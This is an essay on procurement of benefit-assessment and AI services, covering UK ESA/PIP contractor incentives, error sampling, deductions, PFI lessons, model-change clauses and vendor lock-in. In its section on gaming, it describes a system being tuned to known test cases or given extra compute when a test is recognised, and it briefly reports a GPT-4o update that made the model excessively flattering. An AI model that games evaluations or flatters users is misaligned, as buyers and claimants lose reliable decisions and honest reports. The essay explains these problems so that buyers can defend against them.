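Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) supports people whose health limits their ability to work, and Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of a disability. For both benefits, a contractor's health professional assesses the claimant and writes a report, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then decides the claim. Atos assessed ESA claimants until 2015, when Maximus took over through a subsidiary. Atos and Capita split the PIP work from 2013. Since September 2024, the work for both benefits has been divided into five regions, with one company carrying out all the assessments in each. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, the regional contracts are worth £2.77 billion in total and end in September 2031.

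The early contracts paid largely by the number of assessments and made deductions, called service credits, when a contractor missed its targets. The National Audit Office's *Contracted-out health and disability assessments* (2016) found that DWP was paying more and still not getting the volume or quality it had ordered. An ESA assessment cost about £190 under Maximus, compared with £115 under Atos. The backlog was about 280,000 ESA assessments in August 2015. Over the previous 12 months, contractors had met only 13 percent of their targets for limiting substandard reports. PIP reports did get faster, taking an average of four weeks, down from 29 in mid-2014.

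Some of these problems began with DWP's own targets. DWP required Maximus to complete a million ESA assessments in 2015–16 because it needed about that many to control benefit spending. It did not work out whether enough health professionals were available, and it refused to negotiate the target with bidders. It also let bidders rely on staff training assumptions it knew were too optimistic. Maximus could not hire and train enough people, and DWP later cut the target to 911,000.

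The quality targets measured the wrong thing, because auditors could mark a report below standard for spelling, grammar or too many abbreviations even if an official could use it to decide the claim. In 2015 auditors marked roughly a tenth of Atos's PIP reports below standard, while DWP sent back about 0.1 percent as unfit for a decision. Neither figure shows how many claimants got the right decision. The PIP contractors also audited their own reports, and nobody independent checked the results. A standard based on writing quality would be even less useful for AI, because a language model rarely misspells a word and can write a fluent report with the wrong conclusion.

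Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee found in 2018 that all the contractors were still missing their quality targets. By 2023 DWP was planning to rebuild the whole service. The National Audit Office's *Transforming health assessments for disability benefits* called the plan ambitious and said it could make assessments substantially cheaper, faster and more accurate. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee warned that contractors could blame DWP's new computer system if they missed their standards, according to Civil Service World's *MPs sound alarm on DWP’s £1bn Health Transformation Programme*. An AI supplier could likewise blame incomplete records from the department. A contract can limit such disputes by requiring the supplier to report a data fault within a few days of noticing it, or lose the right to use it as an excuse.

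### Did the contracts reward refusals?

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Functional Assessment Service Agreement* (2023) is its contract with Serco for south-west England. Serco receives a target cost for running the service and can earn a target fee on top, depending on its performance, including the quality of its reports. If Serco completes fewer assessments than its monthly target, DWP can withhold some or all of the fee it has earned. If Serco completes more, it can claim an extra payment for each one above the target, provided it meets conditions that include report quality. None of these payments depends on whether the claimant gets the benefit, so the contract does not support many claimants' belief that DWP paid assessors to refuse benefits. DWP makes the final decision, and Serco's staff may not comment to claimants on what it is likely to be.

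The contract does put pressure on the supplier to work quickly. A supplier that takes more time and care can miss its volume target and lose money it has earned for good reports. Suppose a company earns £100 for each assessment, and an hour of a nurse's time costs £40. Cutting the assessment from two hours to one adds £40 to the company's profit whether the claimant wins or loses. A £50 bonus for each refusal would instead reward the company for refusing claims, even when the nurse took the full two hours.

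Volume pressure and a refusal bonus should therefore produce different errors. Mistakes caused by volume pressure should cluster in complicated cases and busy weeks, and some should favour the claimant. A refusal bonus should increase wrongful refusals and reduce wrongful approvals, even in simple cases. A buyer can relieve volume pressure by setting a realistic target and deducting payment for errors, but it can only deal with a refusal bonus by removing it or attaching heavy penalties, as with contingency fees.

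Even so, hurried assessments probably do lead to more refusals than approvals. Claimants qualify by scoring points for activities they find difficult. An assessor who doesn't ask about bad days may miss a difficulty, and the claimant loses the points. An AI system that overlooks a page of medical evidence would make the same kind of mistake. These mistakes can feel to claimants much like a policy of refusing people.

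Pressure to refuse can also come from inside a company. In 2012 Channel 4's *Dispatches* secretly filmed a trainer telling a new Atos assessor that the company would question anyone who put more than about 12 or 13 percent of claimants in the group needing most support. Atos and DWP denied that there were targets. Comparing assessors with the average is a reasonable way to find careless work, but the average becomes a quota if assessors expect trouble for departing from it. A contract for an AI assessor should therefore not require the system's approval rate to stay close to the historical average.

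### Why appeal rates are a poor measure

According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), claimants won 67 percent of PIP hearings between April and June 2026. They won 46 percent of ESA hearings and 45 percent of those about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. Yet DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* report that tribunals overturned only 3 percent of initial PIP decisions.

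Both PIP figures are correct, but neither measures how often decisions are wrong. As with the challenges to Concentrix's decisions, people who reach a hearing tend to have strong cases, and some bring new evidence. The 3 percent figure leaves out people who gave up after a wrongful refusal and those who won earlier in the process. Hardly anyone appeals against a wrongful approval, so a supplier whose pay depended on appeals could protect its income by approving every doubtful claim.

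Appeals are still useful for finding faults. If one region's claimants win far more often than another's, or if people with epilepsy win unusually often, the buyer knows which assessments to check. But the figures arrive late. Benefit cases that ended in that quarter were 37 weeks old on average, and an AI supplier may have changed its model several times in that period.

### Defining an error

A better test is to have independent staff decide a sample of cases again from the beginning. They should see the evidence but not the system's recommendation, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already read. When they reach a different decision, a senior reviewer should compare the two without knowing which came from the system. The system's decision counts as an error if the senior reviewer finds it clearly wrong.

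Some cases are close enough for two careful officials to disagree. The buyer can find out how often this happens by giving the same 200 cases to two reviewers. If the reviewers disagree on 8 percent, it would be unfair to fine a supplier for every disagreement with a single reviewer. The buyer should deduct payment only for clear errors but record the other disagreements, because a steady rise in them may be an early sign of trouble.

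Reviewers who only read the file will miss some errors. If the system should have asked for a doctor's letter and didn't, a reviewer with the same incomplete file may reach the same wrong decision. For part of the sample, reviewers should phone claimants and collect any missing evidence.

The regional contracts do some of this. DWP draws a random sample of reports every day and grades them itself. For ESA and Universal Credit, it gives an unacceptable report a C, or a U if the recommendation is also wrong. This lets it set a stricter limit for wrong advice than for poor work. From the second year, a supplier falls below the contract's minimum standard if more than 6 percent of reports get a U, or more than 9 percent get a C or a U. But the main check is still an audit of the written report, which costs less than making a new decision and is more likely to miss things the assessor never asked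 about.

The buyer should measure wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. Suppose a system approves 70 percent of claims, and 5 percent of all its decisions are wrong. The error rate could be 2 percent among approvals and 12 percent among refusals. The overall rate would not show that nearly one refused claimant in eight should have received the money.

The buyer should also report errors by group, such as people with mental illness, people who speak little English, and people assessed by phone. A random sample of 400 will contain only about 20 people from a group that makes up 5 percent of claimants, so the buyer needs to sample extra cases from small groups. About 200 cases from a group give a margin of 3 points either way if the error rate is 5 percent. With 20 groups, one may well look unusual by chance, so the buyer should check a fresh sample from that group before taking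 money back.

### How many cases to check

If reviewers decide *n* cases again and find that a share *p* are wrong, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In a sample of 400 cases with an error rate of 5 percent, the margin of error is about 2.1 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 7 percent. If the true rate rose from 5 to 6 percent, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from 20 to 24, and a sample of this size would detect the change about one time in six. In a service that decides a million claims a year, that rise means 10,000 more wrong decisions annually.

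The table assumes that each new decision costs £200, close to the price of a Maximus assessment in 2015.

| Cases decided again | Margin at a 5 percent error rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±2.1 points | £80,000 |
| 1,825 | ±1 point | £365,000 |
| 7,300 | ±0.5 points | £1,460,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. Under the regional contracts, DWP aims for a margin of 1 percentage point on its main quality measures over each rolling three months. If it decided 1,825 cases again in every region every quarter to estimate how many decisions are wrong, it would spend about £7.3 million a year. That is a small expense for this information, at less than 2 percent of the contracts' average annual value.

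Even 1,825 cases will not reliably show a one-point rise in the error rate from one quarter to the next. For a good chance of detecting it, the buyer would need about 8,200 cases in each quarter. A sudden rise is most likely when the model changes, and the buyer can test a change of model with fewer reviews. The buyer can run the old and new models on the same 10,000 claims and have reviewers decide only the claims on which the models disagree. If there are 400 of these, the margin on the change in the error rate is about 0.4 points, and reviewers do no more work than for the first sample. This requires the supplier to keep the old model available until the test is over.

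### Setting the deductions

For a deduction on each error, the rule that it must exceed the saving from careless work becomes:

deduction per error > saving per case ÷ rise in the error rate

Suppose careful checking costs an AI supplier £4 a case and cuts the error rate from 8 percent to 5 percent. To make checking worthwhile for the supplier, the deduction must exceed £4 ÷ 0.03, or about £133, for each estimated error among all decisions.

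A cap on deductions can make it profitable to skip the checks. If the supplier handles 100,000 cases a year, skipping them saves £400,000. If the contract pays £5 million and limits deductions to 6 percent, the supplier can lose at most £300,000, so it gains at least £100,000 by doing careless work. Under the regional contracts, when a supplier's report quality falls below the floor in three months out of nine, DWP can deduct up to 6 percent of that month's target cost. It can also withhold fees, appoint an adviser or end the contract, so deductions are not the only deterrent.

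Deducting payment for each error is also better than setting a single pass mark. A supplier well above the mark can let quality slip without losing money, and one far below it loses nothing more by getting worse, as in WISeR's lowest quality band. With a deduction for each error, random variation in the sample will make the bill fluctuate, but averaging over several months reduces this.

The £133 is a minimum, and the harm an error does may justify much more. Take a benefit of £100 a week that officials review after three years. A wrongful approval costs the public £15,600. A claimant who accepts a wrongful refusal loses the same amount, and one who appeals may go without £3,700 during a 37-week case. But £100 a week usually matters far more to a disabled person on a low income than to the Treasury. A buyer that gives a claimant's pound twice the weight of a taxpayer's should set the deduction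 for a wrongful refusal at twice that for a wrongful approval. The weighting is a political choice, and ministers should make it openly before companies bid.

Some errors warrant even stricter standards. The regional contracts require 100 percent of claims from people near the end of life to meet their deadlines, so a single late case counts as a failure.

### How suppliers game quality measures

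The easiest way for a supplier to raise its score without making better decisions is often to close cases early. If an AI system asks a claimant for a document and closes the claim after seven days without a reply, the supplier has completed a case at almost no cost. The regional contracts remove this incentive by not counting a case towards the volume target if the claimant misses the appointment, fails to return the form or withdraws. A contract for an AI assessor should copy this rule, and reviewers should also sample the cases that closed without a decision.

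Suppliers can also avoid hard cases. The ESA and Universal Credit terms limit this by generally requiring assessors to take new claims in date order. An AI supplier could also send hard cases to human staff and report the system's error rate only on the rest, so the standard should cover every case that enters the service, whether a person or the system decides it. The buyer should draw its sample from its own record of referrals. DWP draws its PIP sample from a daily list that the supplier provides, so a supplier could leave out a bad report unless DWP compares the list with its own records.

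The procedure for disputing grades can also inflate them. Under the regional contracts, a supplier has four working days to challenge a grade and can then ask for a further review. It has no reason to challenge a grade that is too high. Even if DWP's auditors grade too high as often as too low, this process will mostly correct the grades that are too low. A second auditor should check a random sample of the good grades as well.

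Finally, a supplier can tune its system to the test. If the buyer uses the same 500 cases every quarter, the supplier's engineers will learn which answers the reviewers want. They may adjust the system until it gets those 500 right, even if it does no better on new claims. This can happen without any cheating, because engineers normally work on the errors they can see.

Hidden test cases that change regularly make this much harder. A department could keep 3,000 cases that independent staff have already decided, use 300 each month, then retire those and replace them with newly decided cases so that the set keeps up with changes in the rules. The cases should arrive through the normal channel with realistic names and dates, because a supplier that can recognise a test can use a better model or more computing time for it. The department can also run some retired cases again. If the system gets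 97 percent of the old cases right but only 91 percent of equally difficult new ones, the supplier has probably tuned it to the old ones. Departments will need legal advice on removing personal details from real claims, and staff must make sure a test case never triggers a payment.

### When human review is a real check

Many AI contracts require a person to approve each decision, or at least each refusal. This helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to find mistakes and can overrule the system without being penalised.

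Review time is the easiest of these to check before signing the contract. Suppose a system recommends 100,000 refusals a year, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read a typical file. The supplier will need about 33,000 hours of review a year, or 21 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours each. If its bid includes only five reviewers, each file will get less than five minutes, and the reviewers will have to approve most recommendations without reading the evidence. A daily case target can have the same effect after the contract starts. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit by patients to go ahead.

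The British disability system also relies on human review, with an official considering every report before deciding a claim. DWP's statistics to April 2026 suggest that this catches fewer mistakes than it should. DWP changed its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing in 19 percent of appeals against initial PIP decisions and 45 percent of appeals that followed a review of an existing award. It had normally considered each decision twice before the appeal, first when making it and again when the claimant asked for a reconsideration. New evidence explains some of the changes, but probably not all.

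The blank and incomplete decision letters in the WISeR programme raise similar doubts about its clinicians' reviews. A software fault could have caused the faulty letters, but a reviewer who checked each letter before it went out would have noticed the problem.

If reviewers accept 99.5 percent of a system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. The buyer can find out which by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases and reviewers catch 80 percent of the planted errors, about 1 percent of final decisions will be wrong, assuming the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch 10 percent, the review lowers the error rate only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent.

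The contract should set a minimum catch rate for planted errors and a minimum number of review hours, based on how long careful reviewers took during a trial. It should ban daily case targets for individual reviewers and bonuses for agreeing with the system. For a sample of cases, reviewers should record their own decision before they see the system's recommendation. Human review in name only can also cause legal trouble in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people extra protection when a significant decision about them involves no "meaningful human involvement".

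## Setting the contract's length and handling changes

A buyer and a supplier agree the price and the quality standard before the service starts, and both can be out of date within a year. Ministers change the benefit rules, computing gets cheaper, and the supplier replaces its model. A long contract makes such changes harder to deal with, because the buyer has to negotiate each one with a supplier that no longer faces competition. Britain learned about this problem from the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), which tied public bodies to single companies for decades.

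### How PFI worked

Under PFI, investors set up a company to build one asset, such as a school, hospital or road. The company borrowed about 90 percent of the money. Once the asset was ready, the public body paid an annual charge, usually for 25 to 30 years. The charge covered the debt, the investors' profit, maintenance and sometimes services such as cleaning.

The National Audit Office's *PFI and PF2* (2018) reported more than 700 of these contracts in operation, including some under PF2, a similar scheme that replaced PFI in 2012. The assets had a capital value of about £60 billion. Public bodies paid £10.3 billion in charges in 2016–17 and still owed £199 billion, with payments running into the 2040s. The £199 billion covers decades of maintenance and services as well as the assets themselves. The government stopped signing new PFI contracts later in 2018.

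PFI was expensive mainly because companies pay more to borrow than governments do. Repaying £100 million in equal instalments over 30 years costs about £34 million in interest at 2 percent and £73 million at 4 percent. IBTimes UK's *Taxpayers to shell out £200bn for private finance deals* reported the audit office's examples of schools that cost 40 percent more than they would have with public money, and hospitals that cost up to 70 percent more.

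Public bodies had a strong reason to sign anyway. Most PFI debt did not appear in official government debt figures, and the cost of a new building did not count against a department's capital budget in the year it was built. Five of the six departments that answered the audit office's question on this said their capital budgets would not have covered the investment without PFI. In the first 12 years of PFI in the health service, new investment averaged £0.5 billion a year more than the charges. By 2018 there were few new projects, and the charges had passed £2 billion a year. An AI supplier can tempt a department in the same way, with a low price in the first year and higher prices later.

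### What PFI did well

A PFI company earned nothing until the building was ready to use, and it bore the cost of any construction overruns. It also had to keep the building in good condition. When a wall collapsed at an Edinburgh primary school in 2016, the council closed 17 schools and withheld payments to the company that ran them. Officials told the National Audit Office that the company was responsible for fixing the faults.

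The Treasury defended PFI by arguing that moving these risks to investors could be worth more than the extra interest. Five of the eight departments that answered thought PFI gave them more certainty over construction costs, and four out of five thought it led to better maintenance. The evidence on efficiency was weaker. The audit office found that PFI hospitals paid about as much for services as other hospitals, and the Department for Education found that the form of finance made little or no difference to the cost of building a school. The audit office also complained of a lack of data on PFI's benefits.

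Most of these benefits do not require a 25-year contract. As the audit office pointed out, a public body can control overruns with an ordinary fixed-price building contract and protect maintenance by setting money aside for it. An AI buyer can likewise refuse to pay for any hour the system is down, even in a one-year contract.

### An empty school and expensive sockets

Parklands High School in Liverpool opened in 2002 in a new PFI building and closed in 2014, after pupil numbers fell. The council went on paying about £4 million a year for the empty building, under a contract that ran until the late 2020s. If the council had borrowed the money itself, it would also have had debts to repay, but it could have sold the building or stopped spending on services that nobody used. As with a volume guarantee, the council had agreed to keep paying even if the need disappeared.

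Small changes caused trouble much more often than closures. In 2008 the National Audit Office examined changes to operational PFI contracts. Public bodies had spent about £180 million on such changes in 2006. The price of an extra electrical socket ranged from about £30 to £300. Some sockets are harder to fit than others, but a school that needed one generally had to buy it through the PFI company. The company could add a management fee and had little reason to look for a cheaper electrician.

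As these contracts near their end, a company can also raise its profit by spending less on repairs to a building it will soon hand over. The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) examined this risk and found that many public bodies did not know enough about the condition of their buildings to object. About a third of those surveyed expected formal disputes. In 2023 Barry White and Andrew Fraser, who reviewed PFI relationships for the government, warned that relations had worsened and that disputes were making handovers harder. An AI supplier that doesn't expect its contract to be renewed has a similar reason to stop spending on quality in its last year.

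### How far the comparison goes

An AI contract can repeat PFI's two main mistakes, which were to commit for longer than anyone could forecast and to let the supplier price changes without competition. If only one company understands a department's claims system, the department is in much the same position as the school that needed a socket, because no other supplier can compete to make the change.

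The economic case for a long contract is much weaker for AI, however. An AI supplier usually has far less to recover than a PFI company, which had to recover the cost of a hospital from one customer. A hospital building also lasts for decades, whereas a developer may retire a language model within a year or two of releasing it.

PFI charges rose at least partly with inflation, which made some sense for cleaning and repairs, but the price of AI computing has been falling fast. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. The newest models have not become cheaper nearly that quickly, but a department that needs only its current level of performance can expect to pay much less each year.

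### Five years at a fixed price

Suppose a department agrees to pay £4 million a year for five years, and the market price of the same service halves every year. The market price would fall from £4 million in the first year to £250,000 in the fifth. Over the five years it would total £7.75 million, while the department would pay £20 million. If the contract also raised the price by 3 percent a year for inflation, the department would pay £21.2 million.

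That example treats the whole service as computing. In a claims-review service, most of the money may go on staff, security and support, which do not get cheaper as quickly. If computing makes up only £1 million of the first year's price and the other £3 million stays the same each year, the five-year market price is £16.94 million. The fixed price is then 18 percent too high, which is still a large overpayment but much smaller than in the earlier example.

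The table compares four ways of setting the price, assuming that both sides can observe the market price.

| Terms | Five-year bill if the whole price halves each year | Five-year bill if only the computing part halves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for five years | £20.00 million | £20.00 million |
| Supplier keeps half of each fall | £13.88 million | £18.47 million |
| Reset to the market price every two years | £10.25 million | £17.56 million |
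| Reset to the market price every year | £7.75 million | £16.94 million |

Bidders can anticipate falling prices, and competition may force them to share the savings with the buyer from the start. If every bidder expected the whole price to halve each year, the winning bid might be £1.55 million a year, which also comes to £7.75 million over five years. But if the supplier's costs followed the market price, it would lose £2.9 million in the first two years and need the rest of the contract to recover it. It would therefore resist any term that let the buyer leave early. A level price can make a supplier depend on a long contract even when it has built nothing. A price that starts high and falls each year keeps payments closer to costs and makes it cheaper for both sides to end the contract early.

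### Choosing the term

If the buyer pays for set-up separately, it can usually keep the first term short. A year is enough for a standard licence. Two years is a reasonable starting point for a service that reviews cases, because the supplier needs several months to connect its system and the buyer needs perhaps another year of results to judge the service. Longer terms make sense for work that only this buyer can use, such as a secure installation for classified records. Even then, the buyer can sign a long contract for the installation and a shorter one for the model that runs on it.

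The buyer should write any extensions into the contract at the start, as options that only the buyer can use. US federal agencies often buy services this way, with a first year followed by several option years. Under the UK's Procurement Act, extending a contract by more than 10 percent of its maximum term is a substantial change, which a department generally can't make without a new competition. One exception is a change that the original contract clearly provided for.

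Renewal can also be a strong reward for quality. In the earlier example of capped deductions, a supplier saved £400,000 a year by skipping careful checks and lost at most £300,000 a year in deductions, so it gained at least £200,000 over two years. If a two-year extension is worth £800,000 in profit, and careless work cuts the chance of getting it from 90 percent to 30 percent, the supplier also loses £480,000 in expected profit, which makes careful work the better choice. The extension would not be enough without the deductions, because skipping the checks saves £800,000 over the two years.

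The possibility of renewal motivates the supplier only if the contract states which results count towards it, such as the error rates for refusals and approvals in the buyer's own sample. The buyer must also be willing and able to leave, which depends on its switching costs. The incentive disappears once no extensions remain, so the buyer should not reduce deductions or sampling in the final year.

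The government loses this advantage if a contract renews automatically. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out the July 2026 version of the standard terms for commercial supplier agreements, under which a licence or service with periodic payments cannot renew without the government's written consent. A supplier also cannot raise prices, lower the overall level of service or significantly alter the government's rights by updating its own terms, unless both sides sign the change. But these protections cover the written terms, and a supplier can replace a model without changing those terms.

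A break clause gives the buyer a date on which it may leave on stated terms. The most useful dates come after the buyer has learned more about the service, for example from a trial, the first full year of error rates or a major change of model. The deadline for giving notice should fall several months after the buyer gets this information. If the deadline is in March and the results arrive in June, the buyer cannot use them to decide whether to leave that year.

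### Benchmarking and sharing falling costs

Price benchmarking compares what the buyer pays with what other suppliers charge for similar work. Many PFI contracts did this for cleaning and catering every five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. Once a year is more sensible, because a benchmark costs much less than a new competition. In the table, when only computing gets cheaper, annual price resets save £620,000 over five years compared with resets every two years, but they require two more reviews. Two benchmarks at £30,000 each would use up only £60,000 of that saving, while two full tenders would wipe it out if each cost more than about £310,000.

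The supplier will say that no other service is comparable, and it may have a point if its system handles unusual records. The buyer can settle much of this argument in advance by naming the test in the contract. For example, it might run 500 of its own finished cases through three other systems each year and compare the cost per correct case. If a system of at least equal quality is more than 10 percent cheaper, the supplier must match its price or the buyer may leave without paying a penalty. Without the right to leave, the buyer could only use the result to negotiate.

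The comparison should use other suppliers' prices, not the supplier's own costs. If the buyer cuts the price whenever the supplier finds a saving, the supplier will soon stop looking for savings or hide them until the contract ends. Economists call this the ratchet effect. If the price instead follows the market, the supplier keeps whatever it saves by being more efficient than its rivals.

Where no market price exists, the two sides can share savings by a formula, such as half each. This gives the supplier a reason to economise, but it also rewards switching to a cheaper but worse model. The contract should therefore require the buyer to pay the supplier's share only if error rates have not risen. More simply, the two sides can agree at the start that the computing part of the price will fall by, say, 30 percent a year. British regulators of phone and energy companies used a similar method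 for decades, holding price rises a set amount below inflation and letting companies keep any further savings. The forecast will be wrong, so the buyer still needs to benchmark the price every year or two.

### Pricing the buyer's changes

Benefit rules, forms and languages will change during almost any contract, and bidders know it. A company can bid low to win, then recover the money by charging more for changes once it no longer has competitors. For example, one company bids £5 million and charges £50,000 for each rule change, while another bids £5.5 million and charges £10,000. With 20 changes, the first costs £6 million and the second £5.7 million. The first bid is cheaper only if the department needs 12 changes or fewer.

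When it invites bids, a department should therefore ask for a price list covering the changes it can foresee, such as adding a new form, updating a rule or producing a new monthly report. It should then compare bids on the total cost, including a realistic number of each change. It needs to estimate those numbers carefully, because a bidder who knows that the department has overlooked a likely change can quote a very high price for it and low prices for everything else.

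For changes that aren't on the list, the contract can set hourly rates and require the supplier to give an estimate, which the buyer may have someone else check. For large changes, the contract should let the buyer hire another company and require the supplier to give that company the access it needs. The supplier should correct its own mistakes at no charge.

### Changes the supplier makes

A supplier can change an AI service without asking, and often without the buyer noticing. A supplier paid by the case has a reason to switch to a cheaper model, and one paid by the token has a reason to switch to a wordier model. Many changes are improvements, and some are made by the model's developer rather than the supplier.

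ServiceNow's *Now LLM Service updates* show how ordinary such changes are. In June 2026 the company, which sells workplace software, redirected requests from a retiring Claude Sonnet model to a newer version and said teams didn't need to do anything. It also changed the default reasoning effort for GPT-5 Mini from "none" to "minimal" and recommended testing for that change. It discontinued its long-term-support option the same month.

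Quality can fall even if nobody intends to change anything. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in its infrastructure had made some of Claude's answers worse over the preceding weeks. Naming only the model and version in a contract would not have revealed this, so the buyer has to test the service as its staff and claimants use it.

### What the GSA clause requires

The final version of GSA's AI clause deals with several of these problems. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) sets out the clause's terms on replacing models, and Will quotes its requirement to report changes that make a model worse.

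| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| It replaces or discontinues a major version of a model | Use reasonable efforts to give access to the successor and its documentation alongside the old model for at least 30 calendar days |
| It replaces or discontinues a minor version | Make the same efforts for at least 15 calendar days |
| It identifies a material change that worsens performance, truthfulness, bias or safeguards | Notify the government within seven calendar days |
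| A third party that controls the model retires it | Notify the government within five business days of hearing from that party, and use best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available |

The notice about a harmful change must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a supplier can't avoid these duties by citing standard terms that let it update its models at will.

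The evaluation windows leave little time for human review. In an earlier example, an old and a new model were compared on 10,000 claims, and reviewers decided the 400 on which the models disagreed. If one reviewer can decide five such cases a day, four reviewers need 20 working days, nearly all of a 30-day window. A 15-day window contains about 11 working days, so the department would need eight reviewers, ready to start almost at once. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. That advice is about safety tests by developers rather than acceptance tests by buyers, but it suggests that 15 days is tight.

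"Reasonable efforts" is also weaker than a guarantee. The law firm PilieroMazza called the same windows in the June draft far less burdensome for contractors than the March version.

A more serious flaw is that the seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies a harmful change. A contractor that never tests its updates may never identify one, so the clause gives it a reason not to test. A buyer can fix this by requiring the contractor to run an agreed set of tests before and after every update and to hand over all the results.

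The duty is weakest where a third party retires the model, because the clause then sets no minimum evaluation window. Such retirements will be common when an integrator or reseller holds the contract. The rule is understandable, since a reseller can't keep a model running after its developer switches it off. In practice the time may still be adequate. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice, from 30 September to 30 November 2026, that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reseller that took all five business days to pass on the notice would have left its customer about 54 days. But if a developer gave only two weeks' notice, the clause would not oblige anyone to provide more.

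### Drafting stronger terms

Other customers get longer notice. The hosting company mittwald promises at least three months before it shuts down or replaces a stable model, and six months for models with long-term support. The University of Florida's *Model Lifecycle Policy* keeps the previous generation of a model available until the end of the semester, so that students don't lose it mid-course. A tax authority could similarly forbid changes in the weeks before a filing deadline. For a system that helps decide cases, 90 days' notice is a sensible request, and an integrator that agrees to it has a reason to choose developers who offer at least as much.

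The contract should define a change broadly, to include any change to the model version, the hidden instructions, the reasoning effort, the safety filters or the documents the system searches. The supplier should keep a dated log of all of these and should not put a change into service until it passes the agreed tests. Urgent security repairs should be exempt from this rule, but should still be tested within a few days. If a change passes, the buyer should have to accept it, since a department that refuses every update will eventually be running a model that nobody supports.

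Some bad changes will pass the tests, so the buyer also needs the right to have the supplier roll back to the previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, within days of releasing it. A contract might require the supplier to keep the old version ready for 90 days and restore it within 24 hours of a request. The supplier should then review the cases that the faulty version decided, at its own expense. If the developer has already retired the old version, the fallback could be another model that the buyer has tested, or human staff. Where continuity matters most, the buyer could choose a model with downloadable weights, which it can run for as long as it likes, but it must then pay for the computers and security work.

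The contract also has to specify who pays for moving to a new model. An integrator that bills by the hour earns more every time a developer retires a model, because it can charge for rewriting the instructions and repeating the tests. If the regular price covers these moves, the integrator has a reason to choose models that will last and to build a system that can switch between them cheaply.

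## Keeping the ability to change supplier

The prospect of renewal improves a supplier's work only if the supplier believes the buyer could leave. Leaving an AI service costs money, because the buyer has to connect the new system to its records, test it and retrain staff. These expenses are the buyer's switching cost. Lock-in occurs when the switching cost is high enough to keep the buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

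### Low prices first, higher prices later

The economist Paul Klemperer worked out much of the theory of switching costs in the 1980s. In a simple version, two companies can each provide a service at a cost of *c* per user, and a customer of one has to spend *s* per user to move to the other. At renewal, the current supplier can charge almost *c* + *s*, because moving to the rival would cost the customer the same amount. Both companies know this before they make their first offers, so a new customer is worth an extra *s* to each, and competition can push the first price down to *c* − *s*. Over the two contracts the customer pays 2*c* per user, as it would if switching cost nothing.

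In this version the early discount fully makes up for the later mark-up. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer (2007) accept in their survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, that competition for new customers can work this well, but conclude that lock-in more often weakens competition and favours established companies. Governments have further reasons for caution. The officials who sign a cheap first contract may have moved to other jobs by the renewal. A low price also encourages an agency to build more of its work around the service, which raises *s*.

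Suppose a department has 50,000 users, and a rival offers an equally good service for $200 per user a year. Moving to the rival would cost $20 million.

| Work needed to switch | Cost |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the connections to the department's other systems | $8 million |
| Retrain 50,000 staff for three hours each, at $50 an hour | $7.5 million |
| Pay for both services for three months | $2.5 million |
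| Get security approval for the new service | $1.5 million |
| Compare the two services on real work | $0.5 million |

Over a four-year renewal, a switching cost of $20 million comes to $100 per user a year, so the current supplier can charge nearly $300 before the department would save money by leaving. The rival can shrink this premium by paying part of the switching cost, and the current supplier may charge less if it does not know the cost. The department should work out its switching cost before each renewal and keep the figure confidential.

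Research on older technology broadly supports the theory. Shane Greenstein (1993) found that federal agencies buying mainframe computers tended to choose a company they already used, even after he allowed for how well each system suited their needs. Some agencies may have done so because they were satisfied with the company. Brian Viard's study of toll-free telephone numbers (2007) is better evidence about prices. Until 1993, an American business that changed phone company lost its toll-free number. Once businesses could keep their numbers, AT&T and MCI lowered their prices on the contracts he examined.

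### What OneGov offered

GSA's OneGov agreements for AI started with prices far below any plausible cost. In August 2025 GSA announced that all three branches of the federal government could use Anthropic's Claude for $1, and days later it announced Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency. By November 2026, two of the five suppliers had moved to discounted prices per token, according to *Buy SI*, GSA's price page for AI.

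| Supplier | First price per agency | Price in November 2026 | End of offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | 50 percent off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40 percent off tokens | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

OpenAI's new agreement started on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says the company is waiving its standard licence fee of $15 per user a month. Agencies make no minimum commitment, so they avoid the problems of a volume guarantee.

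The other renewals are less clear. Google's customers must renew at a per-user price when the promotion ends, according to *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, a page from Carahsoft, the offer's reseller. An agency needs that price in writing before its staff rely on the tool, and it also needs a reliable end date. Carahsoft told buyers that access to Claude under the $1 offer would expire after 10 August 2026, but by late summer the reported date was 30 September.

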